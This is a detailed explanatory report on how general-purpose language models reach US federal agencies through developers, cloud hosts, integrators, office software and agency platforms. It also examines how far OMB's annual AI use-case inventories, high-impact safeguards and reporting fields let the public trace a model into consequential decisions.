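# Tracing general-purpose AI models into high-stakes US government decisions

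## The basic terms and the law behind the inventories

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence in thousands of ways, and since 2020 civilian agencies have had to keep public lists of those uses. Some of that AI comes from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train general-purpose models, mostly large language models built for many tasks. These models often reach an agency inside another company's software, so the company named on the agency's list may not be the one that trained the model.

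Suppose a benefits office buys case-management software from a contractor, and the software sends a claimant's four-hundred-page file to a language model that a different company trained. The model returns a one-page summary. An examiner reads the summary, opens two of the documents it cites and denies the claim. If the summary left out a doctor's letter, the omission helped decide the case, and the claimant may never learn that a model was involved.

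A real case at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, shows part of such a chain. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 deal with the data-analysis company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the pilot could flag pandemic relief loans as fraudulent and that the agency's public list of AI uses omits it. The article names Palantir but no model underneath its software, and a fraud detector need not contain a general-purpose model. In a defence example, the agency, the vendor and the model are all named. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude, through its Palantir contract, in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. The Defense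 Department does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, and the public learned of this one from the newspaper's report.

People affected by a decision need to know about the chain to contest the result. The agency has to answer for the decision, which is harder when AI is involved. Brookings observes that administrators can trace an odd database result step by step but may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit. The agency also needs to know when the model changes, because its earlier test results may not hold for the new version. The developer has rules about how customers may use its model, but it cannot apply them to uses it does not know about.

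### The parties and the paper trail

The company that trains a general-purpose model is its developer. An intermediary is any company between the developer and the agency, such as a cloud host that runs the model on its own servers, a reseller, a software maker that builds the model into a product, or a systems integrator that assembles several firms' products for one customer. The vendor is whichever company the agency names in its public list. In the benefits office, the vendor would be the contractor, and the developer's name would appear only if the agency chose to add it. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can run these open-weight models without the developer's involvement.

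The inventory is the yearly list, and each entry is a row describing one use of AI. Other public records can sometimes supply what an entry lacks. A contract identifier (PIID) links a purchase to federal spending data. Privacy notices (privacy impact assessments and system-of-records notices) describe the personal data a system holds. On the private side, the developer's usage policy sets out what its model may be used for, and a flow-down term in a contract requires an intermediary to pass a rule on to its own customers.

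"High-impact" is an official label defined by a legal test. "High-stakes" is a looser term for any use that affects a person's rights, safety or access to services, whatever label the agency has given it, so the two terms often cover different uses.

### How the inventories became law

President Trump created the inventories in December 2020 through Executive Order 13960, which a later president could have revoked. Congress then wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2023, so a president can no longer end the yearly inventories by executive order alone. The Federation of American Scientists also traces this move from order to statute.

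The Act leaves the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that prepares the federal budget and issues management instructions to agencies. OMB expanded the inventories under President Biden. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and OMB's memo M-24-10 of March 2024 added duties for riskier uses, and OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) drew on both and on the Act. Agencies had to mark uses as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome.

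Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. A further order, 14179, began a review of those inherited policies. That review led to memo M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued on 3 April 2025, which replaced M-24-10 and is now in force. The new memo is more permissive in tone but keeps the inventories, the chief AI officer in each agency and compulsory safeguards for the riskiest uses. Some official pages are out of date. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page, for example, still cites Biden's order and M-24-10 as the basis for the inventory requirement.

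M-25-21 binds agencies but does not itself give the public any rights, as OMB states in a footnote. A person whose claim failed because of a bad summary would have to rely on other law.

The official vocabulary changed again with Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". But the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adopts the existing statutory definition of AI under the new name, and Dickey's *AI by any other name* finds that legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

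### What counts as a use case

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission and services, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies therefore inventory scenarios rather than models or contracts. One general-purpose model can underlie dozens of entries across several agencies, and the definition provides no way to link them.

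The written rules cover a wide range of AI uses. Agencies must list uses that are in development or acquisition, being piloted, deployed, or retired since the previous inventory. This applies whether the AI stands alone or is part of other software, and whether the agency or a third party built it. When in doubt, agencies are to include the use. Under these rules, a fraud-detection pilot like the SBA's belongs in an inventory even if it is not high-impact.

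The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to produce an inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research. An agency may also withhold an entry from the public version where the law allows, for example under a Freedom of Information Act exemption, but OMB does not allow agencies to withhold entries to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of law.

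Another exception matters more for general-purpose models. Since 2025, agencies have been able to report common tasks done with off-the-shelf AI in a separate commercial-product list, where they confirm that they use AI for a task without describing each use. OMB names twenty such tasks, including drafting documents, transcribing interviews and summarising the key points of a lengthy report. The benefits office's summary looks a lot like the last of these, but it would need its own entry if the agency judged the use high-impact.

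### High-impact uses and their safeguards

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
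- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

An AI tool must meet both parts of the test to count as high-impact. A tool can feed into a decision about someone's asylum claim and still fall outside the definition if the agency concludes that its output was not a principal basis for the decision. Most disputes about the label are over the phrase "principal basis". OMB allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight.

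OMB also lists fifteen categories in which it presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision. They include risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, immigration and asylum screening, eligibility for benefits, detection of fraud against government services, federal hiring and firing, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must give the chief AI officer the reasons in writing. The 2025 inventories label uses for which an agency has rebutted the presumption "presumed high-impact but not", and 110 entries carry that label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

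For a high-impact use, the agency must do seven things:

1. Test the AI before deployment. An agency that cannot get at the source code, model or data has to test some other way, for instance by querying the service and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in development must examine it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
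3. Monitor the AI in use, watching for harm and for changes in the system or in its context.
4. Train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Maintain suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe against significant harm where practicable.
6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

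The testing rule shows that OMB expected agencies to buy AI they could not inspect. The monitoring rule is harder to satisfy when agencies cannot inspect the AI. OMB wants agencies to reassess a use after a significant modification, meaning an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But a developer may well replace the model behind a product with a newer one, and an agency that does not know which model it relies on has little chance of noticing.

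Agencies had 365 days to document these safeguards, until 3 April 2026. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI function. Agencies have several ways around this rule. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a specific system by finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Finally, an agency can decide that a use was never high-impact. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around the April deadline, some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. Removing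 the label may correct a mistake or avoid the safeguards, and readers cannot tell which from the new label alone.

The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the annual recertification and public summaries under M-25-21 should still apply to high-impact uses.

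### The size of the record, and what comes next

The inventories have grown quickly. *Federal AI use cases double in 2024 new report shows*, an unsigned web summary, puts the 2023 total at 710, which fits Brookings' finding that the 2025 total was five times as large. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133 entries for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, but Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757 for 2024. Agencies labelled 445 of the 2025 entries high-impact, about one in eight. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425, told FedScoop that it had started reporting research uses it had previously left out. The totals also include retired uses and many that agencies have not fully deployed, so they overstate the number of AI tools in everyday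 use.

The reporting requirements for 2026 are less clear. As of early December, OMB does not appear to have published reporting guidance for the year or a memo replacing M-25-21. Unpublished guidance may exist, because FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* describes how the 2025 version, dated 27 June, circulated inside the government and became public after a reporter obtained it. The administration also moved the 2025 publication deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown. The Act requires an inventory every year, so agencies must still produce one for 2026 even if the fields and the deadline change.

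## How a general-purpose model reaches a federal agency

Federal agencies get general-purpose models by six main routes, which differ in who signs the contract with the agency, whose terms apply, which computers handle the prompts (the questions and files that staff send to a model), and whether a company could replace the model without the agency noticing. The table gives the usual arrangement for each route, though individual contracts can differ. A single product often combines routes, as when a contractor's case-management software calls a model on a cloud host.

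| Route | Who signs with the agency | Whose terms bind the agency | Where prompts go, and who can log them | Can the model change unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription or government edition (ChatGPT, Claude for Government, Gemini for Government) | The developer or a reseller | The developer's, including its usage policy, plus federal contract clauses | The developer's service; the developer and the agency's administrators | Yes, though staff can often see a model name in a menu |
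| Cloud host (Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI) | The cloud company or a reseller | The cloud company's, often with the developer's usage policy attached | The host's servers; the agency, if it turns logging on | Seldom, because the agency's software asks for a model by name |
| Integrator's platform (Palantir, Credal AI) | The integrator | The integrator's, with any flow-down terms from the developer | The integrator's platform, then the host or developer behind it; mainly the integrator and the agency | Yes, unless the contract requires notice |
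| AI inside office software (Microsoft Copilot) | The software maker or a reseller | The software maker's | The software maker's cloud; the software maker and the agency's administrators | Yes, because the software maker picks the model |
| Agency's own platform (DHSChat, USAi) | Cloud hosts or developers sign with the agency that runs the platform | The suppliers' terms for the agency running it; that agency's rules for its users | The platform and the host behind it; the agency's administrators | The platform's operators will know, but the office using it may not |
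| Open-weight model on agency machines | Nobody, or a contractor who installs it | The licence published with the model | The agency's own machines; the agency | No, because the agency has to replace the files itself |

### Buying from the developer

The shortest chain includes only the agency and the developer. An agency subscribes to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, usually in an edition that meets federal security rules, and whoever fills in the inventory knows which company trained the model. Resellers can make the developer harder to identify. According to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), OpenAI sells to agencies directly, through resellers and through cloud marketplaces, so the company in the spending records may be a software distributor.

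For a while these subscriptions cost agencies almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, negotiates one price for all agencies under a programme called OneGov. Its early AI deals charged $1 per agency for ChatGPT, $1 per user for Claude and $0.47 per agency for Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by use, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. Since October 2026 agencies have had half off ChatGPT tokens under a deal that lasts until the end of 2028. Anthropic now gives agencies 40% off Claude tokens (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). The $0.47 price for Gemini has been extended twice and lasts until 28 February 2027 (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

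Because the price was a dollar per agency, officials had little need to justify the purchase by describing the work the model would do. OpenAI says over a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. GSA says its AI deals have reached about 3.5 million federal employees, a total that presumably includes the armed forces or counts some people twice. Both figures count people with access, whether or not they use it.

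Billing by the token gives a better measure of use. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA documents, OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings. A token count shows how heavily an agency uses a model, but not whether its staff were writing press releases or summarising asylum files. Charging by use also makes costs hard to predict, as the analyst firm Gartner warned in a comment that Wilkinson reports. An agency with an unexpectedly large bill has a reason to move its tools to a cheaper model.

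In a direct purchase, GSA adds government terms to the developer's own. Around the start of October 2026, GSA issued a standard AI clause as a "deviation", which let contracting staff use it immediately in new contracts while formal rulemaking continued. The clause became mandatory on 19 October, as Will reports in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). An agency that signed before then may have older, looser terms, so two agencies with the same chatbot can have different rights over it.

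### Renting a model from a cloud host

A cloud host suits an agency that wants to put a model inside its own software. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run models from several developers on their servers, and the agency's programs send prompts there. The agency's contract is with the cloud company, and it may have signed that contract years ago for ordinary storage and computing. Adding a language model may then require no new purchase, so spending records may show only a general cloud contract that does not mention the model.

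The agency does get a good view of which model it is using, because its software normally has to name one in every request. GSA's *API Documentation* for USAi, the AI platform that GSA runs for other agencies, shows a request that includes a model's identifier and a reply that repeats it along with a count of the tokens used. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which one program calls another.) An agency that saves those replies has a dated record of which model answered each time. The record is less precise if the agency uses an identifier that always points to the newest version, because the name stays the same while the model behind it changes.

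### Integrators' platforms

An integrator's platform puts at least one more company between the agency and the model. Palantir sells the best-known platform of this kind, and smaller firms such as Credal AI compete with it. The agency pays for a finished tool, such as a fraud screen or a search across case files, and the integrator decides which models the tool uses. The integrator can send different steps of a task to different developers' models, and it can change this arrangement in a routine update that would leave what agency staff see on screen unchanged.

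The best public account of such a chain comes from defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports that Claude was available for classified work through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, and that this put it on the screens of officials monitoring the Maduro raid. Albergotti adds that Claude played no meaningful role in the capture itself, whereas the Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude to help with the attack. Knowing that Claude was in the software is not enough to tell which account is right.

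Albergotti also talked to people at Palantir and came away with an estimate that language models make up 10% to 20% of any given custom application. Palantir often uses the models to make its programs easier to operate, and sometimes for particular data-mining tasks. The estimate relies on staff of the company that sells the software, and a model's share of the software is a poor guide to its influence on the decision. In the benefits office, the model might account for a tenth of the contractor's product, but if it writes the summary the examiner reads, it may matter more than the rest.

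A developer's usage terms also pass along the chain. According to Albergotti, military planners worried that they might come to rely on a company like Palantir and then learn mid-operation that they could no longer use the technology because the use broke a rule. A civilian agency could likewise be bound in practice by a developer's usage policy that it never signed and may never have read.

### Office software with a model inside

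An agency that already licenses Word, Outlook and Teams from Microsoft can add Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to the same agreement. Staff can then use a language model within those programs. Microsoft's terms apply, its cloud processes the prompts, and Microsoft chooses which model responds to them.

A product's name is weak evidence of who developed the underlying model. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, but since September 2025 it has also offered Anthropic's models in the commercial version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Government editions can differ from the commercial one, so an inventory entry that lists only "Copilot" isn't enough to identify the developer.

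Other software makers have added AI in the same way. GSA's published inventory of its own AI includes the AI features of the messaging program Slack and a customer-service system called FAS Vision Agentforce, both still in development or acquisition when GSA listed them. GSA explains what problem each is meant to solve but doesn't name a model for either. The people who wrote the entries may not have known which models were involved, since software makers have no general duty to tell customers whose models they use.

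### Agency platforms and USAi

Some agencies build their own chatbots and connect them to outside models. The Department of Homeland Security has DHSChat. The Pentagon's genai.mil gives staff access to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for unclassified work, as Albergotti notes. GSA built USAi for the rest of the government and launched it as a free service in August 2025. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use, as Will reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

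GSA says it takes over the tedious part of adopting AI. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues in Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that agencies would otherwise spend months on security authorisation and then run separate pilots that solve the same problems. An official behind the USAi launch told FedScoop that each model goes through three evaluations before agencies can try it on the platform.

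USAi has a chatbot for staff, an API for other software, and a console where administrators control access and compare models. The trade magazine FedTech (2025) describes the API as meant for operational and automated uses, such as processing large amounts of data, rather than for people typing questions. Through the API, GSA currently offers 27 language models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. GSA gets these models through Azure, Bedrock and Vertex AI, so a benefits office's use of USAi involves a chain of at least four parties: the office's own agency, GSA, the cloud host and the developer.

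GSA advertises the platform as a single connection to many models, so that agencies can switch between them and are not "locked into a single provider's platform". One USAi web page features Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but none of them is on the current API list. GSA promises to notify users when it removes a model and tells them to rerun their tests whenever they switch models. The programmer who maintains a tool should therefore learn of a change, but it depends on the agency whether the examiner who reads the tool's summaries also learns of it.

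Responsibility for safety shifts in the same way. The USAi chatbot has built-in safeguards, but GSA warns that a team building its own application on the API is "fully responsible for security and safety". For OpenAI and xAI models, GSA turns on Azure's standard filter, which catches content such as hate speech and violence but would not catch a benefits summary that left out a doctor's letter. For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, GSA adds nothing beyond what the provider has built in.

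According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the platform logs prompts, responses, uploaded documents and the models that users request during the trial period. Each agency's administrators can read their own agency's logs for a limited time, after which the system deletes them. GSA states that the models' vendors have no access to the prompts, responses or documents.

### Open-weight models

An agency can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without a contract with the developer. Its prompts stay on those machines. The model does not change until the agency replaces the files, so any change in the results must come from the data or from how staff use the tool, which makes OMB's monitoring rule easier to meet. But the agency has to supply the hardware and staff, and nobody outside the agency will tell it about known faults in the model.

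Agencies do not always run open-weight models on their own machines. Meta publishes the parameters of Llama 4 Maverick, the only Meta model on USAi, but agencies there use it through GSA's platform, as they do the other models. A contractor can also build an open-weight model into its own product. The agency would then name the contractor as vendor, and the developer would have no customer relationship with either of them and no way to learn of the use. It is unclear how much of this GSA's purchasing rules will allow. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft of GSA's AI clause, partly because it might exclude open-source AI, as Will reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

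### How common each route is

OMB does not ask agencies which route a model took. Its form for 2025 asked whether the agency bought the system from a vendor, had it developed under contract or built it in-house. The form had a space for the vendor's name but did not ask for the underlying model.

Brookings has the best figures on the mix of in-house and contracted development. Most of the 2025 entries don't say how the agency got the system, but more than 1,600 do. Contractors developed about 63% of those, alone or together with agency staff. They had a part in 72% of the deployed uses, but among uses not yet deployed, in-house work and contracting are about even. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on in-house staff because agencies have more capacity than they used to, or that agencies may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into service.

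Neither reading shows who trained the model. Civil servants who build a chatbot on top of GPT can fairly report it as developed in-house, so the 28% of deployed uses that Brookings counts as purely in-house may include many that rely on commercial models. The figures also cover under half of all entries, and the agencies that left the question blank may differ from those that answered it. Brookings also cautions that the inventories leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative launched in early 2025, used inside agencies.

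Counting product names gives much smaller numbers. Government Executive found that 102 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory (just under 3%) used some version of Copilot and 25 (0.7%) used Claude. Most of the Claude entries came from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The Claude figure is a poor guide to current use because the administration later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and GSA has since signed the new discount deal with the company.

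Both counts are probably far below the real number of uses that depend on these companies' models. A name search finds a model only if the agency entered its name, and an agency that bought a Palantir or Slack product will usually enter "Palantir" or "Slack". GSA's inventory lists two of the agency's own tools, USAi and a chatbot called GSAi, without naming the models behind either, although USAi alone offers ten from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI.

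The commercial-product list gives less detail. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) excludes that file from its analysis of individual entries because the file has none. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is a completed list from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears disputes over workplace-safety citations. It lists tasks, with a yes or no for each, a product name and a range for the number of users. For help with writing and for AI in word processors, the Commission answered yes, named "Microsoft 365 apps" and put the number of users at between 1 and 100.

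The Commission's list also shows how searching for product names can mislead. The form prints examples beside each task, including "Microsoft Copilot" for word processors. A search of the whole file for "Copilot" would therefore count the Commission as a user whatever it had answered, while a search of the answers alone would miss it even if it meant Copilot by "Microsoft 365 apps". Anyone who counts products in these lists should say which column they searched.

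Counts of inventory entries don't show how widely chatbots have spread among staff. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told an industry event that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop. Each of those deployments may appear as one inventory entry or a few lines in a commercial-product list.

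### From drafting to casework

A chatbot that every employee can open has no fixed purpose, so employees can start using it for casework without the agency buying anything new. In the benefits office, for example, an examiner might start by using the chatbot to tidy the wording of letters, then upload a claimant's file and ask for a summary. If the summary is good, colleagues might copy the prompt, and after a few months the office could come to treat the summary as a normal first step. Eventually a programmer might connect the case system to the model through an API, so that every new file arrives with a summary attached.

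The agency's public record might not change at any point in that story. Drafting and summarising can both stay on the commercial-product list unless the agency judges the summaries high-impact, and someone would first have to notice that they had become part of how the office decides claims. A purchase would normally prompt that kind of review, but the agency had bought the chatbot long before, for drafting.

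GSA plans for a version of this progression. Whitman's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) sorts the agency's AI into three tiers. The first is the general chatbot, for drafting and summarising meeting notes. In the second, GSA's programmes call models through the USAi API, for example in assistants that compile regulations, check inputs and generate recommendations for contracting officers. The third covers AI inside existing systems, some of it high-impact, such as the face matching that Login.gov uses to verify people's identity. Face matching is not a job for a language model, so the tiers describe how deeply AI is embedded, not the stages a single model goes through. In October 2026 Palmer described GSA as moving from several small pilots to broader "operational use", according to Bracken.

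GSA's AI Oversight Committee reviews every request to use AI. High-impact uses need an impact statement and test results before deployment, and project teams must register their uses again each year. GSA also tells USAi's API users that an API key is not permission to deploy anything and that people should review outputs before those outputs drive consequential decisions. These checks work when a team requests something new, but they are much less likely to catch an examiner who uses a good prompt without making a request.

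It is hard to say how often agency staff use chatbots for casework. GSA's tiers are one agency's plan, and GSA decides few cases about individuals. Ueland's figure shows how many people could be using chatbots this way, but not how many are. Agencies on USAi could find out, because their administrators can read the prompts and uploaded files. They could check a sample for case numbers and claimants' names before the system deletes the logs.

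## What an inventory entry records

Each inventory entry consists of an agency's answers to a questionnaire that OMB writes. The 2025 questionnaire had 32 items, some with two parts, so the published spreadsheet has 36 columns. The items cover what the AI is for, who supplied it, what data it uses and, for deployed high-impact uses, which safeguards the agency has in place. OMB did not include an item for the underlying model.

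### Who writes an entry and where it goes

OMB's guidance for 2025 makes "each agency" responsible for the entries but doesn't name an official who must write them. It calls the exercise a data call, which usually means that a head office sends a form to its bureaus and collects the replies. The manager whose examiners use a benefits tool could have written its entry, or a computer specialist who has never handled a claim could have, and readers can't tell which.

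The agency enters its answers in a form on an OMB website. The deadline for 2025 was 22 December, and agencies then had about five weeks to post a public version on their own sites as a CSV spreadsheet. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has the usual layout, with one file for individual use cases and another for "consolidated" ones, OMB's term for the uses on the commercial-product list. For 2024 the Federal Reserve posted only individual use cases.

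OMB combines the agencies' lists into one government-wide file. On the page for its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, OMB states that it is compiling the submissions that agencies have posted publicly. If so, anything an agency left out of its public version is also missing from the government-wide file, even though OMB may have received it. The file can also become outdated, because OMB encourages agencies to keep updating their own pages. Das and colleagues note that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) retired four uses in a July 2026 update. A copy of the government-wide file from April is therefore out of date on those uses.

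### What an agency may withhold

The agency records on the form whether to withhold the use from the public. Freedom of Information Act exemptions can justify withholding, such as those that protect confidential business information and some law-enforcement records. OMB does not accept internal use alone as a reason. If only part of an entry is sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

An agency can therefore publish an entry without naming the vendor, the detail that matters most for tracing. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reproduces the vendor column for the 445 high-impact entries. Agencies filled it in for 115 of them, but the answers include "Vendor proprietary", "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)" and "AI Service Provider". Some of the blanks are legitimate, since a tool built by an agency's own staff has no vendor. "Vendor proprietary" is harder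 to defend, because federal spending records normally name the companies that agencies pay.

In 2024, OMB required agencies to give a reason for each use they withheld and to publish aggregate figures on those uses. The 2025 guidance includes neither requirement, but an agency that waives safeguards for a withheld use must still publish how many such uses it has and how many requirements it waived for each.

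Agencies may also delete the column of use-case IDs from the public file. Das and colleagues found 704 entries without an ID in the 2025 file. When an agency renames one of those tools, a reader comparing two years' files has to guess from the descriptions whether it is the same tool.

### The fields that help with tracing

Six of the items are useful to someone trying to work back from a decision to a model.

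| Field | What the agency provides | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI classification | One choice from a fixed list that includes classical machine learning, generative AI, natural language processing, computer vision and agentic AI | Narrow the search to uses that probably rely on a general-purpose model |
| System outputs | Free text | See whether the AI writes a summary, gives a score or recommends an action |
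| Vendor name | Whether the agency bought the system, had it developed under contract or built it, plus the vendor "if applicable" | Look the company up in spending records |
| Training and evaluation data | Free text on data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model | Work out whether the agency trained the model or bought it ready-made |
| Authorization to operate (ATO) | Whether the use has this security approval, and the name of the approved system | Search for other documents about that system |
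| Privacy impact assessment | A link, if the assessment is public | Read a fuller account of the personal data involved |

The classification is the best filter, and 2025 is the first year in which agencies chose it from a fixed list. In 2023 they described their techniques in their own words, and in 2024 OMB did not ask. Das and colleagues found that 99.3% of the 2025 entries had an answer, up from 44.4% in 2023. Some detail was lost, because the list allows only broad labels and some of the 2023 answers named specific methods. Agencies also have to pick a single label for each entry. A translation tool built on a large language model might go under natural language processing, and an AI agent that runs on the same model might go under agentic AI, so a search for "generative AI" would miss both.

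In 2025, OMB widened the inventory's data question from data the agency owned to any data. Under the 2024 wording, an agency that bought a model might have had no data to report. It should now describe the developer's training data, though most agencies probably know very little about it.

The security approval often covers a larger system that includes the AI, so, as Das and colleagues point out, readers can't tell from a "yes" whether anyone reviewed the AI itself. The system's name is still useful because agencies tend to write their privacy and security documents about whole systems.

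OMB required agencies to name the vendor only for pilots and deployed uses. An entry may therefore name no company while the tool is still in development, which is when outside criticism might do the most good.

### The missing model field

An inventory entry names a model only if someone types the name into the title or a free-text answer. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* gives examples of agencies that did this and one that didn't. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed Andesite AI as the vendor of a cybersecurity tool and added that it used "AWS Bedrock (via Claude Sonnet)", which identifies the cloud host and the model. NASA gave a version number, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for two chatbots. The Treasury did not mention Claude in its inventory, although a spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code.

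FedScoop reviewed the 2025 disclosures of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. It called this "almost certainly an undercount".

When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools within six months, they had to find out which of their systems depended on Claude. At the Department of Health and Human Services, the AI office switched off staff access to Claude and told the IT chiefs of the department's divisions to concentrate on "understanding dependencies" and finding possible alternatives. If the department's inventory had listed a model for every entry, much of that work would already have been done.

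An entry can be detailed without naming the model. DHS's entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* covers a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses on tips submitted through its website. A large language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts see the summary before they read the details. DHS names Palantir as the vendor and Case Management & Analytics as the approved system, gives May 2025 as the start date, and confirms that the tool involves personal information. It describes the models only as "commercially available" and trained by "their providers". The plural suggests that Palantir uses more than one model, perhaps from more than one developer.

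DHS uses almost the same sentence for ELITE, another Palantir product, which extracts addresses from criminal records for ICE's enforcement officers. The sentence looks like a stock answer. Palantir may have supplied it, or DHS staff may have copied it from one entry to the next.

A model field would be useful even when out of date, because it would give a reader a developer to ask and a date to start from. A reasonable objection is that an agency's annual answer could be wrong within weeks, since software makers swap models often and some products send different tasks to different models. NASA's "Sonnet 3.5" would have misled anyone who read it after the agency stopped using Claude. OMB could also ask for the developer alone, which probably changes less often than the version. Some registers outside the federal government have fields for more information.

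### From 62 fields to 36

The public file shrank from 62 columns for 2024 to 36 for 2025. Some of the reduction was tidying. In the field list that Das and colleagues compiled, eleven of the 2024 columns only held explanations of answers such as "other" or "no", and four date columns became one. OMB also added fields, including a written justification for uses that are presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and questions about whether staff have been trained and whether there is a fail-safe.

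The biggest loss for tracing was the contract identifier. In 2024, agencies had to give the identifier for any system developed under contract, and readers could use it to find the company, the dates and the money. FedScoop reported in mid-2025 that OMB had removed the identifier and added a prompt for the vendor's name. A name is easier to read, but when a vendor such as Palantir has many federal contracts, the reader has to guess which one paid for the tool.

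In FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies’ AI use case disclosures*, Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued in 2023 that a contract ID or a company name would make the inventories a "fiscal accountability tool". The government-wide file had neither in 2023. It included contract IDs in 2024 and vendor names in 2025, but has never had both in the same year. A reader can sometimes find the contract ID for a tool in the 2025 file by looking up the same tool in the 2024 file, but Das and colleagues could match only 1,332 of the 3,611 entries for 2025 to an entry from the year before.

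OMB also dropped a question about human involvement. In 2024 it asked whether the AI in rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses could take a decision or action that significantly affected rights or safety without direct human involvement. More than 60% of the answers were "no". Das and colleagues object that the 2025 inventory has no question about whether a person stands between the AI's output and its effects.

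They are right that this is a loss, but the question would not have identified the benefits office's summary. An examiner signs every denial there, so the agency could truthfully have answered "no" even though the summary shaped the result. OMB also cut a 2024 question that would have been more useful here, about whether the agency used the AI to "significantly influence or inform" decisions that could harm specific people or groups. For a summary that examiners rely on, the answer is "yes".

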